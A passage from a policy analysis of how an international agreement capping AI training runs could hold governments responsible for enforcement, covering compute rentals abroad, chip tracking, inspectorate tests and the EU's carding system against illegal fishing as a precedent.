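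Suppose 60 percent, rather than 40 percent, of the unable states that refuse help also spare connected offenders. The 56 in the last row then becomes 84, and the probability falls to 63 percent. If the figure is 80 percent, as it is for unwilling states, the second sign adds no information and the probability stays at 56 percent. Partners who count the secrecy law twice will therefore be too confident.

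Even 72 percent is well below the 94 percent that the government needed in the example from the sanctions model. To reach 94 percent, Arland's partners would need another independent sign that was about six times as likely to appear if the state were unwilling as if it were unable. Such a sign would be stronger than the other two combined if those two overlapped even slightly. Few of the five tests are likely to produce one. A record of cases stopping once they reach a minister probably comes closest, since an honest shortage of inspectors would rarely produce that pattern.

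The starting belief matters as much as the evidence. An ally of Arland who began at 10 percent would reach only 40 percent after seeing both signs, while a rival who began at 50 percent would reach 86 percent. They could agree on every fact and its weight and still disagree about whether Arland was probably cheating.

### A state that knows the tests

These ratios would change once governments knew that their partners were using them. An unwilling state would start accepting help, since it can obstruct the inspectors later. In the table's figures, 40 percent of unwilling states and 80 percent of unable ones accept help, so acceptance should lower a partner's suspicion that a state is unwilling from 30 to 18 percent. But if unwilling states learn to accept as often as unable ones, acceptance is no longer evidence either way, and suspicion should stay at 30 percent. A partner still using the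 old figures would wrongly trust Arland more after it accepted help.

If Arland were accused of sparing offenders, its obvious response would be to stage prosecutions. Before each review, it could fine two or three small data centres and announce the fines to the press. It might even prosecute rivals of the company it wants to protect, which would help the main offender. Partners would therefore learn very little from the total number of prosecutions. They could check whether the firms paid the fines and whether the owners reopened under another name. They could also ask how the government chose the defendants and what share of the known violations the cases covered.

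Other tests are harder to cheat. To hide a contrast with how it enforces comparable rules, Arland would also have to neglect tax collection or electrical safety, which would hurt its treasury and citizens. Tracing cases from office to office is hard to defeat with a few forged papers, because the records of inspectors, courts and ministers have to agree. But a minister could informally tell inspectors which buildings to avoid, so violations there would never be recorded. The trace would then show few detected violations, which looks like incapacity.

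A government that only stages enforcement is least able to hide it when outsiders measure the violation itself. China could have prosecuted many foam makers, but the readings at Gosan would have fallen only if less gas escaped. Even so, a producer that knew where the stations were could have moved to a region they did not cover.

Some of this imitation would benefit the partners. If Arland has to fine real offenders and let funded inspectors into at least some buildings to look honest, its companies will find it harder to exceed the cap. But honest states would adapt too. A government with six inspectors may send them after a case that will look impressive at the next review and leave a larger violation alone because it would take a year to prove.

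## What rules would stop firms and third countries from giving cover in an AI agreement?

Arland can stage prosecutions because its partners rely on it to police its own companies. An agreement could reduce that reliance by holding Arland responsible for an oversized training run regardless of how many firms it had fined, or by controlling chips before they reach companies. No international agreement yet caps AI training, but researchers have drafted several proposals, and these show how much policing national governments would still have to do.

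### What the drafts leave to national governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as guesses.

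The draft relies little on the host government for chips in declared facilities, because foreign inspectors watch how the owner uses them. It relies more on the government's own policing for undeclared chips. Each party has 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory. It must also prevent oversized runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", punish restricted AI research and protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

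A government that wanted an oversized model could do all of this badly on purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on foreign intelligence and short-notice "challenge" inspections to address it. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself.

Other proposals concentrate on the technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that well-resourced states will try to cheat, and recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors such as power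 meters. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. It divides enforcement into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure new chips are monitored, and finding hidden chips. It does not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

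Satellites can usually find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s without any government's permission, unless someone is actively concealing it. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. To find them, a foreign investigator needs electricity records from the local utility, permission to fly over the area, or building permits and sales records. The host government controls access to much of this, so outsiders depend more on its honesty for smaller sites, where they are also less able to check it. A state that feigned incapacity could hand over incomplete records and blame the electricity company.

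### A run in another country

Suppose Arland's company now wants to train its next oversized model abroad. Its subsidiary in Belland, another party to the agreement, rents 20,000 AI chips, each equivalent to an H100, from a data centre in Corland, which has not joined. No chips cross a border, and the data centre's operator knows only that its customer is a Belland company.

Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The company would reach the draft's limit in

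10²⁴ / (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 seconds

or about 14 hours. But the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set limits as high as 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips about 19 months.

The MIRI draft gives a party 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors and five days to explain a suspicious event. With the lower limit, the run could end before either deadline. A satellite would probably find the data centre, which would draw about 20 megawatts, but would not show who was renting it. Rules for this case therefore have to take effect before the run starts, when the company is arranging the contract, the money and the chips.

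### A duty of result

Under a due diligence rule, Arland can defend itself by showing that it made reasonable efforts. A duty of result removes that defence, because an oversized run breaches the agreement however diligent Arland's six inspectors were. The MIRI draft mostly imposes duties of result. Each party "ensures" that covered clusters are in declared facilities, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when people combine loose chips into a new cluster. This distinction is sensible because a government can more easily know about a 20-megawatt building than about a few chips in a garage.

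Scher and colleagues also presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This saves the parties from arguing about the developer's purpose, but it doesn't settle what the developer's government knew.

A duty of result gives a government a reason not to look for violations, because an inspector who finds an oversized run also finds a breach by his own state. The draft requires the state to report and halt the run but does not give it credit for doing so. Treating self-reported violations more leniently would give the inspectorate a reason to keep searching.

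Baker and colleagues suggest using reports to decide who is to blame. A host government should usually detect a violation before foreign verifiers do, so its failure to report one could indicate that it was complicit. That inference is too strong for a country like Arland, where an honest inspectorate might have missed the run. But the agreement could still make failure to report a breach, without treating it as proof of complicity.

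The main drawback is that an honest state would be in breach even if a company had deceived its competent inspectorate. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that such deception is possible. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, which would give companies more countries like Corland to choose from.

In the case of the 20,000 accelerators, a duty of result may bind nobody, because the run takes place outside Arland and Belland, and Corland has promised nothing. Arland could argue that its company was not "within its jurisdiction" while using chips abroad.

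### Territory, headquarters and funding

To close that gap, the agreement could make a state responsible for a run if the chips are on its territory, the company or its parent is headquartered there, or the money comes from there. Arland could then no longer say that the run happened elsewhere, and Belland could not say that its subsidiary was only following foreign orders.

The MIRI draft already does something similar for restricted research, by forbidding parties to fund it, host it, supervise it or provide chips for it. Scher and colleagues explain that this covers a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second jurisdiction operates chips in a third. But the article on training runs has no such list, and a company that used a familiar method with more chips might not be doing restricted research. The simplest fix would be to put the same list in both articles.

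When two states are responsible, each may wait for the other to act. Belland could say that the parent company made the decision, and Arland could say that Belland should have stopped the contract. The agreement should make each state fully responsible for its own connection to the run. Arland can audit the parent and order it to stop. Belland can question a small subsidiary that suddenly rents 20,000 chips, and freeze its payments if it has no good answer.

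The company could respond by moving its headquarters to Corland or by having an apparently unrelated investor set up a new firm there. The experiments with shell companies showed that the firms that form companies often fail to ask who their customers are. Moving the people is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. If the critical engineers stay in Arland and supervise the run from there, a rule on supervision still applies to them.

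International companies would bear much of the burden, because several governments could claim authority over the same project. Corland's courts might also order the subsidiary to honour a contract that Belland had ordered it to break.

### Counting rented compute at home

An agreement could also count computing power against the home country of whoever uses it. If Arland had a national limit, the 20,000 chips in Corland would use up part of it. The MIRI draft has no national limits, so under it the rule would instead require Arland to declare the run and seek approval as if it were taking place at home. The American rule of November 2026 is similarly based on where the chips' users have their headquarters rather than where the chips are.

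The AI proposals say little about such rentals. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require providers of computing power to check their customers' identities. Only the MIRI draft considers restricting cloud access for non-parties, as an option for the future. That restriction would stop a Corland company from renting chips in Arland, but in the case here a customer in Arland rents chips in Corland. Baker and colleagues do mention that a country outside an agreement could rent chips to someone inside it.

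Under a counting rule, companies would declare all large chip rentals to their home governments, wherever the chips were. Belland would separately report large computing contracts signed by companies registered there and name those companies' ultimate parents. If Belland reported a contract for 20,000 chips and Arland reported nothing, the other parties could ask about the difference without access to either country's inspectors. Comparing European export records with Kyrgyz import records exposed missing goods in the same way.

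Payments could provide another check, though a weaker one for short runs. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the 14-hour run would cost about $560,000 and the 19-month run about $560 million. A bank would probably ask about $560 million but might not notice $560,000.

Arland's company could avoid the rule by buying a finished model from an independent Corland firm that trained it, instead of renting. Arland might see only a software purchase. Preventing this would require rules on buying models, but a buyer can't easily tell from a model how much computing was used to train it.

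The reports would also contain commercial secrets, since a list of who rents how many chips shows which companies are preparing large projects. Governments could limit the harm by reporting only contracts above a high threshold and giving the details to a small technical body.

### Duties that travel with the chips

A supplier can export chips on the condition that the buyer disclose where they are, identify large customers, admit inspectors, and pass the same duties on to anyone who later buys the chips. Under the MIRI draft, parties would announce each transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve it.

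Contracts of this kind are hard to enforce in a country whose courts won't help, so some proposals build part of the enforcement into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or making chips deactivate themselves once they exceed a computing limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to estimate roughly where a chip is from how quickly it responds to servers in known places, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

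Corland's government could not use incapacity as an excuse, because enforcement would not require the government to act. If the data centre refused to identify the company behind the Belland subsidiary, the supplier could let the chips' licences expire. The exporting country would be responsible if it had allowed the sale without these conditions.

These duties would not cover chips that companies had already bought or smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would be enough to supply this data centre five times over. Owners can also decline a software update that adds tracking. Drawing on earlier research, Scher and colleagues expect chip security strong enough to resist a state to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person, which again requires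 Corland's permission.

Whoever controlled a working off switch could shut down a bank or hospital that used the same chips, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. This would protect Corland from one hostile supplier, but if Arland were among those parties, it could protect its own company by withholding approval.

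### No supply to non-parties

Countries that stay outside an agreement can truthfully say that they never accepted its rules. Members can discourage countries from staying outside by refusing to supply those that do. The MIRI draft sets a presumption of denial for AI chip sales to non-parties and a presumption of approval for sales between parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict exports of large quantities of the best AI chips to states not found compliant with international safeguards. Compliance is a better test than membership, because under a membership test Corland could sign the agreement, import chips and inspect nothing.

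The closest precedent is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. It required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty starting in 1990, and exports to those countries starting in 1993. Parties later banned imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could be exempted from these bans if the parties found that it was following the treaty's rules and it supplied the data to show it.

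By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea, whose manufacturers exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, which fits the view that the trade bans in Article 4 worked. But China and India joined only after the parties created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries with the cost. Substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals were also becoming available, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trade bans from the effects of the fund and the substitutes.

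The bans did much less to stop violations within member countries. Much of the illegal trade of the 1990s involved chemicals from member countries where production was still legal, and in 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports. Article 4 also didn't help against the illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China, because China was a member. Even if Corland joined an AI agreement, the other members would still need a way to check how it enforced the rules.

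The AI drafts could also ban purchases from non-parties. Article 4 banned these as well as sales to non-parties, whereas the MIRI draft covers only sales. Such a rule would forbid companies in Arland and Belland to buy large amounts of computing from countries that did not meet the safeguards. It would apply to the contract for the 20,000 accelerators even if Corland had bought the chips years earlier.

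The protocol's parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A ban on models from non-parties would face the same difficulty, because a finished model can be copied over a network and may carry no trace of where it was trained.

Refusing supply would cost exporters some sales and deny chips to hospitals and universities that had no part in a violation. Corland might reasonably see the rule as an attempt by richer countries to control its economy. The agreement could reduce these problems by letting non-parties rent chips in member countries, which the MIRI draft already allows, as long as inspectors can monitor what the chips are doing.

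### Testing the inspectorates

Arland's partners can't learn from any of these rules whether its inspectorate would notice a violation, but they could test it by staging violations themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest that national police pretend to buy or sell AI chips to catch people building secret clusters. They consider these operations very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips, but give them no role in international verification, partly because cross-border operations raise sovereignty concerns.

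Each party could deal with that concern by consenting in advance to a set number of unannounced tests a year by the agreement's technical body. A tester might form a company in Belland, hide its parent company and try to rent 20,000 accelerators. Another might buy loose chips from several dealers and assemble a small cluster that used no prohibited software. If the inspectors missed the cluster, the testers would send in a complaint with its address and record how long the inspectors took to visit.

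The first part of the test shows whether the inspectorate can detect a violation, and the second shows whether it acts once it has the information. A government could no longer dismiss a failure as one unlucky case in a system that otherwise worked well. Suppose Arland claimed that its inspectors caught 80 percent of illegal rentals, but they missed the violation in ten of twenty tests. If the claim were true and the tests were independent, they would miss ten or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. The result would not show why the inspectors failed, but Arland would have to explain or correct a known weakness before the next real violation.

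A dishonest government could pass these tests by checking every new customer thoroughly while still ignoring well-connected companies, because test companies are new and have no friends in the ministry. Officials might also learn the testers' identities in advance. The testers could reduce these risks by using older companies and telling very few people, but they could not easily imitate a firm that the security service wanted to protect.

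Testers also need legal protection, since local police might arrest them for fraud. A government may suspect that testers from a rival country are spies. Using citizens of neutral countries would reduce that suspicion, though probably not remove it.

### Who answers for the 20,000 accelerators?

The table applies each rule separately, assuming that the others are not in force.

| Rule | Who answers | For what |
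|---|---|---|
| Duty of result | Possibly nobody | Arland and Belland can say the run was outside their jurisdiction |
| Territory, headquarters and funding | Arland and Belland | The parent company and its money; the subsidiary and its contract |
| Counting rented compute | Arland; Belland if it hides the contract | An undeclared run by a company based in Arland |
| Duties that travel with chips | The data centre; the exporting country | Breaking the conditions of sale; exporting without conditions |
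| No supply to non-parties | The exporting country; Arland and Belland if the ban covers services | Supplying Corland; letting companies buy computing there |
| Tests of inspectorates | Arland and Belland | Failing to catch similar test rentals |

The rules place duties on the states that have joined the agreement and on companies that want to keep buying chips. They do not bind Corland's government, because it never joined.

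The strongest combination for this case is a duty of result based on headquarters and funding, plus a ban on buying large amounts of computing from non-compliant countries. Arland would then be in breach if its company made the contract, even if no one could show what the chips had computed. Counting rented compute would make the contract easier to discover. The combination still depends on someone connecting the Belland subsidiary to its parent, so its main weakness is a well-hidden owner.

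### Chips from other suppliers and in smaller buildings

A ban on supplying chips to Corland fails if someone else will sell them. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, but that China is developing its own supply chain. Their draft avoids most of this problem by making China a founding member, so inspectors would monitor Chinese chip factories too. An agreement between only the United States and its allies would not give inspectors access to those factories.

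The allies could still restrict chipmaking equipment. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. These restrictions could slow an outside supplier but would not stop it from selling what it could already make. The ban on buying computing from Corland would be more durable because it applies to Arland's company no matter who made the chips.

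Arland's company could also spread its chips across 200 rented containers, with 100 accelerators in each, instead of using one large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site of this size fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment, so a satellite image would show very little. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips could together do a large training run.

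Rules that count chips by customer would still count all 20,000 if the company rented every container under one name. If it rented them under 200 company names, the rules would work only if those companies' registration records identified the common owner. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster and restricts research into dispersed training. These provisions define what is forbidden but do not help anyone find the containers.

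The problem is likely to grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, the company could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 2,200 chips, far too few for satellites to reliably find the building that holds them. Restrictions on research might slow the trend, but an agreement that relied mainly on finding buildings would weaken every year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to hold up better, although they suggest that on the order of a million AI chips have owners nobody has identified, about fifty times as many chips as the company needs now.

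### Governments that will not accept these duties

Many governments already accept intrusion comparable to foreign inspectors and test purchases, though some would reject these measures as violations of their sovereignty. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and states allow this partly because they want access to nuclear technology. The MIRI draft similarly offers states chips in exchange for inspections, and it permits less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

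Unequal treatment is a stronger objection. Under the draft, the United States and China can veto inspections, while a smaller country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, although it has a say in who they are. Such a country could fairly object to proving its good faith to two powers that don't have to prove theirs. Removing the veto for inspections on a council member's own territory would answer this objection, but it might drive away the two countries the agreement needs most.

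Other governments may object to guaranteeing what private companies do. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed, lets parties choose how to treat the private sector, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That choice might be tolerable in a treaty of general principles, but in an agreement to limit training runs it would leave out most of the activity, since private companies own many of the largest data centres.

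The United States has accepted duties over private firms before. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country joined the Montreal Protocol. A federal government may still have a real difficulty if its constitution gives provinces control over buildings or electricity. It could accept a duty of result for the few sites large enough to see from space and promise reasonable efforts for the rest. If it refused to guarantee compliance even at the large sites, its partners could treat it like Corland the next time its companies ordered chips.

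## What response is justified when intent cannot be proved?

Suppose Arland has accepted a duty of result, a company there exceeds the cap, and the government again blames its six inspectors. Arland's partners think there is a 72 percent chance that the government is unwilling to enforce the cap. If they punish it for bad faith now, there is a 28 percent chance that they are punishing an honest government, but if they wait for proof, it may never come. They could instead use an intent-neutral response, which follows from the oversized run whatever the reason for it.

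Imposing the same consequence whether or not a failure is deliberate removes the reward for feigning incapacity. In Bapat and colleagues' model, a sponsor of terrorism benefits from being mistaken for an honest host, but it gains nothing from the mistake if both face the same consequence. Arland would likewise gain nothing from keeping its inspectorate small, because the excuse of too few staff would not change the consequence. Its partners would also not have to reveal how they gather intelligence, as they might in a dispute about motive.

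Responses that ignore intent can punish weak states for being weak. A government that tried and failed loses as much as one that never tried. If a state is so weak that its efforts hardly change the number of violations, threatening a penalty cannot improve its conduct, and imposing one only makes it poorer.

This objection is weaker for data centres than for terrorism or fishing. A poor country with too few patrol boats cannot reduce the length of coast it has to patrol, but Arland can refuse to license a forty-first data centre until it has enough inspectors for the first forty. Many legal systems make factory owners pay for some accidents they could not have prevented, partly because the owners chose to run the factory. Arland similarly chose to host its data centres, though a government that inherited them from its predecessor has a stronger objection.

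### Measures that limit exposure

The sanctions model required 94 percent confidence largely because punishment could wreck an honest host's policing. A pause on chip deliveries would not weaken Arland's inspectorate in that way. It would also reduce the harm whether Arland is unwilling or unable to enforce the rules, because there would be fewer chips to misuse.

Suppose a pause costs the suppliers 2 units in lost sales. It prevents harm worth 4 if Arland is unwilling to enforce the cap and 1 if Arland is unable to. If q is the probability that Arland is unwilling, the pause is worthwhile when

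4q + 1(1 − q) > 2

which means that q must exceed one third. Now suppose a broad trade sanction costs the same and also prevents harm worth 4 if Arland is unwilling, but adds harm worth 4 if Arland is unable, because it starves the inspectorate. The condition becomes 4q − 4(1 − q) > 2, so q must exceed 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds comes from what each measure does to an honest state.

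Resident inspectors help most when Arland is honest, because they do work it lacks the staff for. If Arland is dishonest, it has to obstruct them, and they can report the obstruction. Both measures have drawbacks for Arland, since a pause may delay a hospital's order and inspectors may see commercial secrets. A pause also does nothing about chips already in the country.

### The EU's yellow and red cards

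Since 2010, the EU has used a system against illegal fishing that does not require proof of intent. The EU accounts for about a third of world trade in fishery products by value, so losing access to its market can hurt an exporting country. Wild-caught sea fish may enter only with a certificate from the flag state confirming that the catch was legal. Officials in European ports can't easily tell whether a certificate is true. In 2019 they received about 285,000 certificates and rejected 29 imports, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022). The EU therefore also assesses whether the country issuing the certificates controls its fleet.

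The legal test is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008). The EU may list a country as non-cooperating if it "fails to discharge the duties incumbent upon it under international law" to prevent illegal fishing. Officials consider whether the country answers their requests and whether its fines take away what offenders gained. They do not have to show that its government knew about the fishing or wanted it. (The European Commission's *Illegal fishing*, a public summary, describes the targets as states "turning a blind eye", which implies knowledge that the regulation does not require.)

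The Commission, the EU's executive, first sends the country a questionnaire. It usually has experts check a sample of certificates, and it visits if the country agrees. It may also offer training or advice. Most countries make the necessary changes at this stage. If a country does not make them, the Commission issues a yellow card, a formal warning with reasons and an action plan. The country can dispute the evidence. It has six months to improve, and the Commission can extend this period. The country faces no sanctions during this time.

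If the country still does too little, it gets a red card, and EU members must refuse fish from its vessels. Once the Council, where the member governments vote, adds the country to its list, EU vessels may no longer fish in that country's waters. Since January 2024 the listed country's vessels have also been barred from EU ports, and EU nationals may not own or manage those vessels, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)171* (2024). To get off the list, the country has to show that it has fixed the problem.

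By the time of the 2022 audit, the Commission had issued 27 yellow cards and lifted 14, after one to four years. Six countries had received red cards, and three had left the list of non-cooperating countries. Two more red cards brought the list to five countries in 2023: Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago (OCCRP's *Trinidad and Tobago Listed as Non-Cooperative in Combating Illegal Fishing*).

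### Did the fishing change, or only the law?

A 2011 evaluation found weak controls in Thailand, and four years of talks achieved little. After its yellow card in 2015, Thailand passed new fisheries laws, introduced criminal penalties for the worst cases and set up a new control system. The Commission lifted the card in 2019. It had lifted South Korea's yellow card in April 2015, after the country tightened the rules for its distant-water fleet, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016).

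The case of Comoros shows the benefit of not having to prove intent. Its authorities did not know where their fleet was fishing outside national waters or what it caught there. They had let representatives around the world run the vessel register, which offered the Comorian flag to foreign owners. The auditors describe the main problem as an inability to meet flag-state duties, but it also looks like chosen incapacity, because the state had given up control of the register it needed. The EU could issue a red card in 2017 without deciding which description was right.

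There is less evidence that illegal fishing itself declined. The auditors cite laws, penalties and control systems as successes, but not smaller illegal catches. Oceana (2022), a conservation group that supports the cards, also reports better governance in its case studies, but says the resulting benefits are "difficult to quantify" because the reforms were recent. Vessels can also switch from a red-carded country's flag to another and keep selling to the EU, so a country's record may improve because its worst vessels have left.

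Some reforms did not last. The Commission lifted yellow cards from Panama and Ghana, then issued new ones after their efforts weakened. Panama's government said in November 2026 that it met 75 percent of the EU's requirements. But the newspaper *La Estrella de Panamá* had found earlier that year that only 14 percent of the longline fleet had satellite monitoring, according to its article *Gobierno de Panamá cifra en 75% el cumplimiento* (2026). The fisheries authority put the share at 34 percent, measured by the fleet's capacity rather than the number of vessels. By either measure, most of the longline fleet still lacked satellite monitoring almost seven years after Panama's second card.

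The deadlines can also be extended for years. Ghana received its second yellow card in 2021 and still had it in July 2026, according to Business & Financial Times' *Fisheries sector fears protracted validity of EU yellow card* (2026). Vietnam received its card in October 2017, partly for a lack of effective sanctions (HCSS's *Efforts to lift the EU's yellow card* (2025)). Nine years and five inspections later, its deputy prime minister was still calling the card's removal a particularly important political task, as Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026) reports. Long extensions are fair to a government that is reforming slowly, but they also let one that is only pretending to reform keep its access to the EU market.

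After seven years under an EU yellow card, Trinidad and Tobago received a red card, and its trade ministry replied that the EU took just 0.022 percent of the country's fish exports (*A fishy affair*, Trinidad and Tobago Newsday, 2023). A ban puts little pressure on a country that sells almost nothing to the EU, and where it does put pressure, it may hurt people who broke no rule. *Effects of the EU's carding system for IUU fishing*, which examined every country carded up to 2020, warns of disrupted trade and possible harm to vulnerable coastal communities.

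### Does the EU spare its large trading partners?

Critics say that the EU picks on small countries, and the auditors' figures partly support them, since the EU had little or no fish trade with 14 of the 27 carded countries. The Commission responds that many of these countries register foreign vessels for a fee, and that those vessels' catch can reach Europe through other countries. Thailand, Ecuador and Vietnam also received cards despite exporting a lot of fish to the EU, so a large trade has not by itself protected a country from a warning. Trade may still affect how the Commission treats a country after the warning, though Vietnam's long time on a yellow card could equally reflect slow progress that the Commission wants to encourage.

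China is the hardest case for the EU to explain. The Commission has not given China a card and deals with it through a working group on fisheries control and trade. South Korea and Thailand have working groups too, but they also received cards. To show favouritism, critics would need to compare the evidence against China with the evidence that earned other countries a card. The Commission publishes its reasons only when it issues a card, so outsiders cannot easily make that comparison.

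European owners may also benefit from lax flag states. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The European Union Can Curb Illegal Fishing by Closing Vessel Registration Loopholes* (2026) cites an Oceana study that found EU citizens and companies owned at least 105 large vessels at high risk of illegal fishing, some of them registered in yellow-carded countries. The 2024 ownership ban covers only red-listed countries. The EU is also gentler with its own members. The Commission found that weak controls in Denmark, Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands had led to overfishing and underreported catches, and it responded with action plans and legal proceedings rather than import bans.

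An AI agreement could reduce these suspicions by setting in advance how many failures trigger a response, using the same number for large and small members, though that number would be hard to choose.

### Punishing by number

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel with the same difficulty. The firms agree to produce less so that prices stay high, but none can see how much the others produce. A fall in price could therefore come from weak demand or from cheating. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, the firms all produce freely for a set period, which costs all of them money, and then cut production again.

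If the firms choose well which price triggers a price war and how long the war lasts, none of them cheats. They still start price wars when demand is weak, even though they can work out that nobody cheated. If they forgave a low price for that reason, cheating would become profitable and the agreement would collapse. Price wars therefore maintain the incentive to cooperate without requiring a judgment about any firm's intent or guilt.

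In *Optimal Imperfection?*, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke (1995) conclude that a moderate penalty, which tolerates some breaches, can serve the members of a trade agreement better than a strict one. Leaders do not know which domestic lobby will demand protection next year, and sometimes they will give in. If every lapse brought a severe penalty, governments would either refuse to sign or see the agreement break down in repeated trade wars, but with no penalty they would give in to every lobby.

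For chips, suppose that an honest state suffers one large diversion a year on average despite its efforts, and a tolerant state has four. If diversions happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly n diversions in a year is

P(n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

The honest state has a 36.8 percent chance of no diversions, 36.8 percent of one, 18.4 percent of two and 6.1 percent of three, which leaves 1.9 percent for four or more. The same calculation gives the tolerant state a 57 percent chance of four or more. The table shows how often each kind of state would set off different triggers. The three-year columns show the chance of setting off each trigger at least once in that period.

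| Partners act at | Honest, one year | Tolerant, one year | Honest, three years | Tolerant, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 98% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 91% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 76% | 22% | 99% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 57% | 5.6% | 92% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 37% | 1.1% | 75% |

If partners act on every diversion, an honest state faces a penalty in most years and has little reason to stay in the agreement. If they set the trigger at four diversions, they nearly always avoid penalizing an honest state and still catch most states that tolerate diversion within three years.

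The trigger also determines how large the penalty must be. Suppose tolerance is worth $10 million a year to Arland. With a trigger of four, tolerance raises the yearly chance of a penalty by about 55 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about $18 million to make tolerance unprofitable. With a trigger of five, the chance rises by only 37 points, so the penalty must exceed $27 million. The higher trigger penalizes fewer honest states, but those it does penalize lose more.

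If ten of an agreement's hundred members are tolerant, even a trigger of four will catch about two honest members in a year, along with about six of the tolerant ones. Partners should therefore choose a consequence that an honest state can bear, and they should not describe it as proof of cheating.

All of this assumes that partners see every diversion, but a tolerant state has good reason not to look for its own. If only half of its diversions are detected, it reaches the trigger of four in 14 percent of years instead of 57. If only a quarter are detected, its record looks the same as that of an honest state that reports everything. An honest state that hires better inspectors, on the other hand, may find more diversions and reach the trigger. Partners should therefore rely mainly on cases they discover independently, such as chips that turn up in another country, and give little weight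 to those a state reports itself.

The trigger should also rise with the number of chips in a country, because a large hub will have more diversions than a small one even if both governments try equally hard. A single smuggling ring could carry out four diversions in a month, which would violate the assumption that diversions are independent, so partners could count each ring once.

### From help to restriction and back

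Treasa Dunworth, a law professor, places technical help and sanctions on the same range, from soft to hard enforcement (Dunworth 2019, in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*). Arland's partners could move along that range in four steps.

They would begin by offering help and setting a deadline. Once Arland sets off the trigger, they might offer to pay for fifty inspectors and give Arland 90 days to let the inspectors start work. The EU's initial six months would be too long here, because training a model cannot be undone, whereas a fishing vessel can still be kept out of port the following year. Suppliers could also schedule large chip deliveries for after the deadline.

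If the deadline passes without results, Arland's partners would no longer have to show that it could have done more. Instead, Arland would have to explain the lack of results, with records of what its inspectors visited, which cases they opened and where those cases stopped. A very weak inspectorate may not have kept such records even if it is honest, so help should come first.

The next step is to impose restrictions, starting by pausing chip deliveries and sending resident inspectors. The restrictions should begin automatically unless the other members vote to stop them, so that one friendly government cannot block them. The EU's fishing rules come close to this, since the Council lists a country by qualified majority, whereas the EU's ban on certain exports to Kyrgyzstan needed the agreement of every member state.

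Under the EU regulation, officials must take a poor country's lack of capacity into account, and by the end of 2015 more than 55 developing countries had received EU technical help, according to IUU Watch's *Third country carding* (2016). But if claiming incapacity can prevent a restriction, countries have an incentive to claim it. The agreement could give countries with limited capacity more money and a somewhat longer first deadline, without exempting them from the pause.

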